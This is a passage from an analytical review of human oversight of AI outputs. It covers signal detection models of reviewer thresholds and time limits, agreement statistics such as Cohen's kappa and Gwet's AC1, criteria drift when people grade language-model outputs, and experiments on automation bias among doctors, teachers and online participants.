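*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured both quantities in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without AI, some received AI recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but received no recommendation. The threshold here is how much evidence a participant needed to say that the theme was present, so it isn't a threshold for reporting an AI error.

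Thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three versions with recommendations than in the version without AI. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI. The researchers also found no significant differences in sensitivity or overall accuracy, though this doesn't prove that accuracy was identical, and the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. Still, the referral letters show how a shift like this can escape notice. If the doctor who counts both mistakes equally lowers her threshold by 0.34, she catches about 10 wrong letters instead of 6 and falsely flags 8 instead of 3, but her accuracy only falls from 95.2 to 95.1 per cent.

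An organisation that tracks only its reviewers' accuracy could therefore miss a large change in the errors that get through. It needs to record *H* and *F* separately.

### Choosing the standard before counting

*H* and *F* depend on which outputs the standard counts as wrong. Deciding which outputs are inaccurate is often straightforward, but Langer and colleagues point out that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before deciding which are unfair.

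*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of a hiring software provider that promises to select every minority group at a rate at least 80 per cent of that of the most successful group. The software selects 30 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the promise, so a reviewer who flags it has caught an error. If the provider had promised only 70 per cent, the same flag would have been a false alarm.

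The 80 per cent line is part of the standard and defines what counts as unfair, while the reviewer's threshold is how much evidence she needs before she reports unfairness. Suppose the software invited three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the line, but one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. A reviewer who fully accepts the 80 per cent rule might therefore want to see more cases before reporting unfairness. Her colleague might say nothing because he thinks the rule is the wrong test, in which case more data would not change his mind.

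Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider's figure doesn't bind the reviewer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. The provider, the employer and a court could therefore give the same reviewer three different scores.

The choice of standard also limits what a reviewer can catch. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong letters repeat errors in the medical record, as with the bisoprolol dose. A doctor who checks letters against the record can catch at most the other 30. Her *d*′ is zero for the 20 copied errors, because those letters match the record as well as the correct letters do. At *c* = 0 she catches about 23 of the 30. If she happens to flag a copied error, she will pass the letter when she checks the record again.

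Her catch rate is therefore 77 per cent if the practice scores her against the record, but 46 per cent if it scores her against the facts about the patients. Lowering her threshold or giving her another hour with the record won't raise the ceiling.

### Time

More time can help with detectable errors. Suppose the doctor takes several looks at a letter, and each adds independent evidence with the same average difference, *δ*, between wrong and right letters. After *n* looks, the difference between the two means is *nδ*, but the standard deviation is only √*n*. Sensitivity is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so *d*′ = *δ*√*n*. It grows with the square root of time, so a quarter of the time gives half the sensitivity.

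Cutting the doctor's time from six minutes to ninety seconds would then lower her *d*′ from 1.5 to 0.75. At *c* = 0 she would catch 32 wrong letters instead of 39 and falsely flag 336 right ones instead of 215. If she counts both mistakes equally, her best threshold rises to 3.9 and she flags almost nothing. Rubber-stamping is therefore the rational policy in the model, because a quick look almost never produces enough suspicion to justify stopping a letter. Telling her to be more careful won't help unless she also gets more time, a better source or a different instruction about how to weigh the two mistakes.

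The square-root rule probably overstates the value of rereading. A second look at the same sentence mostly repeats the first, while one call to the pharmacy might answer the question. Some checks are also more like a search than a judgment. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model looked for planted errors in companies' financial statements, one line at a time. It caught about a third of them with one lookup and all of them with nine. The gains diminished with more lookups, consistent with the square-root rule, but in this case a complete search left no doubt.

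The instructions in that experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups therefore add up to 27 minutes, and checking everything is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence of how people search.

### When there is more to review than time allows

Naito states the limit on an organisation's review time as

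*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. (This capital *C* has nothing to do with the threshold.) If a practice sends 1,000 letters a month and wants six minutes spent on each, it needs 100 hours of doctors' time. If it has only 25, either 750 letters go out unread or each letter gets ninety seconds.

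Naito observes that errors get through whether doctors check every letter briefly or check a sample fully. The signal detection model can help to choose between the two, if the square-root rule holds and the doctors adjust their thresholds to suit. When a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag, a brief check of every letter is as beneficial as avoiding about 278 false flags, compared with 130 for a full check of 250 letters chosen at random. When a miss is only four times as bad, the figures are about 2 for the brief check and about 11 for the full check. Brief checks produce only weak suspicions, which are worth acting on only when a miss is far worse than a false flag.

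The shortage can also grow. Naito assumes that the total load, *V* × *L*, grows by a fixed percentage *g* each year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount, a fraction *a* of its initial level. If capacity starts at *s* times the load, with *s* greater than 1, the load overtakes it at the time *T* that solves

(1 + *g*)^*T* = *s*(1 + *aT*).

For example, an office might start with twice the capacity it needs and add a tenth of its original capacity every year. If its load grows by 30 per cent a year, the load will exceed capacity after about 3.9 years. This must happen eventually because compound growth always overtakes growth by fixed steps.

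If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and there is no further hiring, doubling capacity adds only 2.6 years to the time remaining, and permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent adds 11.4. Halving the growth rate to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time remaining. Naito therefore favours limits on how much people can submit over more reviewers or faster tools. Hiring can solve the problem permanently only if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load.

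Naito calls the capacity condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". Nobody has fitted it to the records of a real office, and the 30 per cent figure is an illustration. The argument about growth is also meant for places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month's increase doesn't establish a growth rate. The argument fits a family doctors' practice poorly because the number of letters it handles depends on how many patients it has, so hiring may well keep up.

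### What the model leaves out

The basic model treats every error as equally harmful and equally easy to see, and it keeps the doctor's sensitivity and threshold fixed all day. Real reviewers tire, and they learn from the letters that come back. Suspicion may not follow a bell curve, and its spread may differ between wrong and right letters. The model also leaves out what happens after the doctor flags a letter. If the doctor correctly stops a letter but then types in another wrong dose, catching the error hasn't prevented any harm.

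The model also leaves out any advice from the AI system. Suppose the drafting software marks letters for which its confidence is low, and it marks 30 of the 50 wrong letters and 95 of the 950 right ones. The base rate of errors is then 24 per cent among marked letters and 2.3 per cent among the rest. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best policy is to use two thresholds, one for each indication the system can give. If the doctor's own evidence is independent of the marks and she counts both kinds of mistake equally, her thresholds should be about 0.77 for marked letters and 2.5 for unmarked ones. She then catches about 16 errors instead of 6.

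But she misses 19 of the 20 wrong letters that the software did not mark. These omission errors aren't evidence of automation bias, because she gives the marks the correct weight.

A reviewer who weighs advice correctly should never do worse with it than without it, because she can always ignore it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings with an AI system whose accuracy fell in stages from 90 per cent to zero. Half of the participants gave a verdict before they saw the AI's advice and could then revise that verdict. Their first verdicts stayed about as accurate throughout, but as the AI deteriorated, their final verdicts, made with its advice, became less accurate than their first ones.

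The experimenters had told participants that the system was 96 per cent accurate in validation. Participants who believed this had good reason to doubt what they heard, so part of the harm may have come from using a threshold that was sensible for a base rate that was no longer true. The signal detection model can describe that mistake, but it can't predict how quickly people will notice that the base rate has changed. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported the decline before the experimenters asked about it.

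## How consistently reviewers apply a standard

In the signal detection model, outputs are already classified as right or wrong. Reviewers have to decide which are which, and two people with the same instructions may judge the same output differently. Researchers measure agreement by giving several people the same items and counting how often their verdicts match.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors at the family practice separately review the same 100 referral letters.

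| | Doctor B flags | Doctor B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Doctor A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 letters, so their raw agreement is 90 per cent. This figure overstates their consistency, because two doctors who each flagged a tenth of the letters at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Both would flag a given letter with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

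Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these doctors it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Kappa depends heavily on how often the reviewers object. If each doctor had flagged half the letters and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.80. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share flagged. For the doctors in the table, AC1 is 0.88, twice their kappa.

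When one of these doctors flags a letter, the other flags it only half the time. This plainer figure is often more useful for human oversight.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of the same kind in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 26 per cent of these papers in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2021. Each time, the second committee rejected about half the papers that the first accepted, and vice versa. These figures imply a kappa of about a third in both years.

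### Scientists who reviewed the reviews

In a more detailed study of their own, Kim and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the published reviews, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The researchers split every review into individual criticisms, 2,960 in all, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging them.

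For each criticism, a scientist decided whether it was correct. If it was, she rated its significance on a three-level scale. If it had at least some significance, she also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms.

| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
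|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On a common verbal scale, the scientists' agreement about whether criticisms were correct was "fair" by kappa (0.28) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.82). Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 because the scientists accepted most criticisms, which lowers kappa. AC1 is a reasonable choice for describing the verdicts as a whole, but the high value is less reassuring about agreement on errors. If the two scientists in each pair rejected about the same share of criticisms, the figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 40 per cent of the time.

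The scientists agreed more about which AI-written criticisms were incorrect (kappa 0.47) than about which human-written ones were (0.12). This may be because each AI criticism had a stated main point and supporting quotations, whereas the human ones were ordinary paragraphs. The layout also made the AI criticisms easy to identify, and the study can't show whether that affected the ratings. Training or joint practice might have increased agreement, since the scientists received only written guidelines.

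Significance was the hardest to agree on, and some of the scientists' comments suggest this is because it can be judged by different standards. One AI reviewer criticised an ecology paper for making global projections from models in which the factors under study explained only 5 to 36 per cent of the variation. The ecologist who judged this criticism thought 36 per cent was impressive. The AI reviewer was applying a general idea of a weak model, while the ecologist was comparing the figure with what is normal in her field. Reviewers told only to rate "significance" could use either standard.

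### When reviewers find different faults

Agreement statistics require a shared list of items, but reviewers often have to find the problems themselves. So Kim and colleagues also compared the criticisms that different reviewers raised about the same paper. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and counted a pair as similar if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper.

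| Pair of reviewers | Similar pairs of criticisms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI model | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

These percentages would be well below 100 even if two reviewers agreed completely, and they fall as the lists of criticisms get longer. If two reviewers wrote identical lists of nine distinct criticisms, only 9 of the 81 possible pairs would match, or 11 per cent. With identical lists of four, a quarter would match. The human reviews contained nearly nine criticisms on average, and the AI reviews, which the researchers capped at five, contained about four. Part of the gap between humans and AI models is therefore due to the number of criticisms in each review.

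An AI model classified the 65,704 pairs across all the comparisons because there were too many for people to classify. It matched the human labels on 152 of the 164 pairs in a test set, a kappa of 0.85. But it wrongly called about 3 per cent of dissimilar pairs similar, which is a large error when only about 3 per cent of pairs are actually similar. The researchers corrected for this, but their test set contained no pairs of human reviewers, so they had to assume the correction also works for those.

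When two humans reviewed a paper, one also made 25.8 per cent of the other's criticisms. An AI model also made 27.1 per cent of a human's criticisms. Three AI models together commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83 per cent of a human's criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46 per cent of cases.

Reviewers' criticisms can all be correct even when few of them overlap. One doctor might notice a wrong dose and another a missing allergy in the same letter. In the study, 26 per cent of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised. The scientists judged 82 per cent of these to be correct, compared with 84 per cent of those that a human had also raised, a difference small enough to be chance.

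Low overlap suggests that each reviewer leaves many faults unreported. If reviewers search independently and every fault is equally easy to see, the share of one reviewer's findings that a second also reports estimates the second reviewer's catch rate. On those assumptions, a human reviewer reports about a quarter of the faults, and three reviewers together report about 59 per cent. The true catch rate could be lower, because several reviewers may report the same obvious faults and all miss the subtle ones. It could also be higher, because reviewers may notice a fault and decide that it isn't worth mentioning. Either way, if a reviewer told to "review this" reports no problems, a manager has little idea what the reviewer has ruled out.

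### Disagreement over ground truth

Researchers and managers usually judge a reviewer by comparing her verdicts with ground truth, but somebody has to produce the ground truth too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of hiring software that learns from past applicants labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". These labels are opinions, but the software is trained as if they were facts.

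Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied this problem for 11 months at a large American hospital. Radiology managers there were considering five AI tools whose developers had reported high accuracy, often measured against labels from qualified radiologists. None of the tools met expectations when the hospital tried them.

To run these trials, the managers had to create their own ground truth. For software that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, they took the average of two senior radiologists' estimates. For software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, they used the consensus of two radiologists. For brain tumours, they used outlines from a single specialist. For breast imaging, they usually used one radiologist's opinion, along with laboratory findings or a three-month follow-up where available.

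Some of these tasks have no agreed answer. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing the X-ray with reference images in an atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. If one radiologist says nine years and another says eleven, the average is ten, which neither thinks is correct. More testing would do little to settle the question. By contrast, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area in a breast is cancer.

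The managers also changed what counted as an error in the chest X-ray trial by moving an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". This altered how many patients the software should send to the front of the queue, so any accuracy figure from the trial partly reflects their decision.

Disagreement among experts can't excuse every poor result, though. One manager complained that the tumour software's outline included half the patient's scalp. Radiologists may differ by a few millimetres on where a tumour ends, but they don't need a precise standard to reject that outline. Uncertain ground truth matters most for close calls, where it also limits how well a score measures a reviewer's accuracy. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a reviewer who gets every case right will score only 90 per cent.

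### Standards that change during review

People can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine people with experience building AI software to grade a language model's outputs and develop automatic tests for them. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

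The participants kept changing their criteria for a good answer (the separate requirements that make up a reference standard), which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add requirements when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model gave such answers, they wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns.

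A change like that can make a system look much better even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose each answer lists three entities, and each entity has a 90 per cent chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. If all three must be proper nouns, 27 per cent of answers fail. If two are enough, only 3 per cent fail.

Participants also sometimes interpreted the same written requirement differently. All of them wanted to exclude hashtags, but one thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. They would have discovered the disagreement only by grading an example.

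There is some evidence that reviewers drift towards whatever is easiest to judge. Three participants in Shankar and colleagues' study found it hard to keep all the requirements in mind at once. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. They were judging the output by its similarity to ones they had rejected rather than by its quality.

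*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) suggests something similar. Its participants became more inclined to add requirements about formatting and readability after seeing a model's outputs. This doesn't show that they stopped caring about accuracy, and a patient leaflet should be readable. The danger of favouring presentation over accuracy is greater when time is short, because a doctor can see at a glance that a referral letter is well laid out, but not that the dose is right.

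An easy measure can still be useful if reviewers don't mistake it for the standard. Another participant in Shankar and colleagues' study proposed plotting the lengths of a batch of outputs and checking the unusually long or short ones for other faults. Reviewers would then use length to choose which outputs to examine more closely, but they would still have to read them.

### Can anyone fix the standard in advance?

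Criteria drift is a serious objection to the advice that organisations should name a standard before review begins. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues needed requirements to grade outputs, but had to start grading to discover what those requirements were. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their requirements to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this with the law, where new cases keep unsettling the standard.

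A standard can change after reviewers start using it. An organisation can number its versions, record which one each reviewer used, and recheck earlier items when the standard changes. Suppose a doctor notices after 200 letters that the drafting software has turned "?heart failure" into "known heart failure". The practice can add a rule about uncertain diagnoses, call the result version 2 and recheck the 200 letters for that one problem. Shankar and colleagues suggest much the same approach, citing teachers who update their marking schemes and regrade earlier work.

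Rechecking takes time, and it can't undo treatment a patient has already received. Reading a trial batch before any letters go out would prevent some of the harm. One participant in the study wished the software had made everyone look at 20 examples before choosing their requirements.

Keeping versions of the standard also makes it easier to tell whether a change addresses a newly discovered problem or just relaxes the standard. The rule about uncertain diagnoses responds to a danger that nobody had thought of. Changing "all" to "most" may only mean that reviewers have got used to the system's mistakes. That change might still be right if the original requirement was needlessly strict, but somebody should have to give a reason other than how often the system fails.

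Later studies found similar changes but did not settle what causes them. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) reports that some people made their requirements more precise as they worked, while others made them broader. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* asks whether its participants had improved their standards or merely reacted to the outputs they happened to see. A study could test this by giving one group of reviewers outputs from a good system and another group outputs from a poor one. If both groups ended up with similar standards, that would suggest they had improved them, whereas a more lenient standard in the second group would suggest that reviewers were adjusting to bad work.

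Software designers have begun to treat changing standards as normal. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that helps users work out their requirements from examples. The paper also points out that this is not enough, because the resulting rules must score every item, including those unlike the examples.

### The same rule, different ideas of fairness

People who have learned an explicit rule may still apply it unevenly. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues used signal detection theory to study how people recognise gender discrimination. The study did not involve AI, but the task closely resembles checking an automated decision for unfairness.

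Participants first learned how a company awarded pay rises. Each employee had three performance scores, and those with an average above 3.5 deserved a rise. Participants moved on only after they had predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. They then saw 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, each shown with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged the decisions they suspected were biased. In the first of the five studies, the panel had denied rises to 32 women who deserved them and granted rises to 32 men who didn't.

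People flagged more decisions as biased when the panel had denied a pay rise than when it had granted one. The harm of a denial only slightly affected how well people could tell biased decisions from unbiased ones, but it greatly lowered their threshold for objecting. People were also more inclined to suspect bias when a case fitted the familiar pattern of a woman losing out or a man being favoured.

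The last study investigated where these effects came from. Jakob and colleagues reasoned that an observer first decides what the fair outcome would have been and then, if the panel did something else, decides whether gender was the cause. They compared the main task with one in which participants awarded the pay rises themselves. With no panel to suspect, any remaining effect had to come from people's idea of a fair outcome.

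Harm affected the standard people used to judge fairness, while familiar patterns affected how they explained an unfair outcome. Harm could, for example, lead people to relax the official rule without saying so. Someone who thinks an average of 3.3 is good enough will see denying a rise at 3.4 as unjust and granting one as fair. In a signal detection analysis that scores her against the official 3.5, she appears to need less evidence to object to denials, when she is actually applying a lower standard.

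An employer who saw only the threshold might tell the reviewer to be less suspicious, when she needs to discuss what the rule is for. Jakob and colleagues likewise suggest different remedies depending on whether people misjudge merit or causes. Their participants were members of the public who judged invented cases online and were told that the cases were relatively close calls. Trained staff with clearer cases might therefore follow the rule more closely.

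### Agreement and truth

When two reviewers answer the same yes-or-no question by the same standard, and the question has a right answer, one of them must be wrong if they disagree. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study disagreed about the correctness of 14.2 per cent of the criticisms that two of them judged, so at least 7.1 per cent of all the verdicts on those twice-judged criticisms were wrong.

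Agreement between reviewers doesn't limit how many errors they could share. Doctors who all relied on the same faulty records, as with the bisoprolol dose, could reach perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) while all making the same mistakes. This is a particular concern with AI reviewers, because the three models in the study raised the same points more often than people did, but each was correct less often than the best human reviewer of each paper.

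An AI judge can also agree with human reviewers as often as they agree with each other without being a good judge. Kim and colleagues had AI models repeat the scientists' task. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9 per cent of the time, while the scientists agreed with each other 85.8 per cent of the time. But the scientists had accepted about 88 per cent of the criticisms as correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have done about as well. For the same reason, rewarding reviewers for agreeing with one another may encourage rubber-stamping, because reviewers who approve everything without reading it always agree.

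## Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers who agree on a standard may still apply it differently once they have seen a computer's answer. One reason is automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names, and that it is hard to prove in a working system because for many decisions nobody knows the right outcome. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation may have been swayed by it, or may have reached the same view on her own.

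Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers and making some of the advice wrong on purpose. They then compare people who saw the wrong advice with a second group, and the comparison measures different things depending on what that group saw. If the second group saw no advice, the comparison shows whether wrong advice does harm. If it saw the same advice attributed to a person, the comparison shows whether people treat a machine differently from a colleague. If it saw only right advice, the difference between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help.

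Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Later laboratory studies followed the design of a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which used a simulated flying task. Some participants had an automated aid that occasionally failed, and others had only their instruments. People with the aid missed events that it didn't announce (omission errors) and followed wrong instructions that their instruments contradicted (commission errors).

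### How much weight advice deserves

Following wrong advice isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a head scan shows a bleed, in a group of patients where half have one. The software is right about 90 per cent of scans, both with and without bleeds, so it is nine times as likely to report a bleed when there is one as when there isn't. It reports a bleed. The doctor's own reading points the other way, at 3 to 1 against. If her evidence is independent of the software's, her odds in favour of a bleed should be

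odds = 9^*w* × 1/3,

where *w* is the weight she gives the advice. The correct weight is *w* = 1, which makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour. She should therefore follow the software, although it will be wrong in a quarter of such cases.

Automation bias means giving the advice a weight above 1. Even if the reviewer gives it too little weight, say *w* = 0.7, the odds are still about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the advice, so she follows it. A reviewer can therefore undervalue an AI system and still make commission errors, which means following its advice when it is wrong. Counting those errors shows how much harm wrong advice does, but not whether reviewers trusted the system too much.

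### Checking figures that an AI extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an unusually large experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants judged whether each figure was correct, using rules that stayed on the screen. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

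The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure, while the rest only had to flag it. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The typing requirement made people flag fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 without the requirement. This advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems mainly to have raised people's threshold for objecting.

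The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or too few people thought they could win it. The accuracy of the first three figures made no meaningful difference either. This counts against the idea that first impressions determine how people treat a system from then on, though three tables may be too few to create much of an impression.

People's attitudes to AI and automation predicted their performance better than demographic characteristics did. Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people about these attitudes, and 1,230 of them did the task a week later. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain the result.

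The sceptics' advantage may also depend on the number of planted errors. Suppose a sceptic flags five percentage points more of the wrong figures than an enthusiast does, and five points more of the right ones. The sceptic's accuracy is then 0.7 points higher when four figures in seven are wrong, but 4.5 points lower when only 5 per cent are. An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment might catch more errors but have lower overall accuracy.

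Participants' accuracy depended far more on what they had to understand than on the conditions the researchers varied. They caught 82 per cent of the figures with typos such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and participants judged it correctly only 21 per cent of the time.

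Automation bias is a poor explanation for some of these failures, because people who don't understand a standard can't apply it, with or without AI advice. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they can't tell how many of the same mistakes people would have made alone.

### Teachers and a mark of five out of ten

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed almost all the difficulty from the task. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in their own subject, with each of its five answers already labelled correct or incorrect and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggestion to either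 a colleague or an algorithm.

Each teacher then entered a mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

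Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers left 22 per cent more of the error in an overly harsh mark uncorrected when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had given it. That figure is adjusted; the raw averages differ by about 14 per cent. For overly lenient marks, they found no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the effect of the AI label depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

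Most of the teachers' error had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark still ended up almost 1.4 points from the fair one, although they could have worked out the fair mark by counting ticks. The AI label added about 0.3 points. Since every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from that of teachers' own ideas about grading, such as taking marks off for a bad mistake.

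The effect of the label on harsh marks was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. It was small and not significant in each comparison group. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall effect.

These teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." This result and Beck and colleagues' finding about sceptics can both hold, because the experiments made different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while Goulas and colleagues compared two labels within a group that was lukewarm on average. A wary group can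 defer to an AI label even if its wariest members defer less than the rest.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. They attribute about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh marks to the grader's perceived ability and 47 per cent to its perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100 because the two perceptions overlap. But teachers rated the grader only after entering their mark, and according to a commentary by Silicon Canals, someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate the grader well.

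Perceived ability could explain the effect in this way only if the AI label made the grader seem more able. But on average, teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, for both harsh and lenient marks. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the plausible idea that people mistake severity for skill.

### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the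 six.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent with unmodified advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

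These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in only about 62 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong, almost 29 points below the other group. Consulting the model was voluntary, so some of the doctors who got these cases right may never have read the wrong advice. The trial was also small. It had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking sound advice rather than from being misled. Every doctor had the training, so the trial can't be used to tell whether training reduced the damage.

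*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven of them graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers graded only 45.5 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3 per cent when it was right.

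This comparison, too, is between right and wrong advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals gives better evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the level reached without advice, and that right advice raised it greatly.

The way an AI system presents its advice can also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares several formats. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. They improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow wrong advice when it listed possible diagnoses.

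All of these doctors were judging cases for research. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) examined whether physicians in a trial with real patients were copying a language model's assessments into their notes. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of physicians who had the model's help from those of physicians who didn't. It did little better than chance, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the trial didn't test responses to planted errors, so it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

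### Overseers who were meant to prevent discrimination

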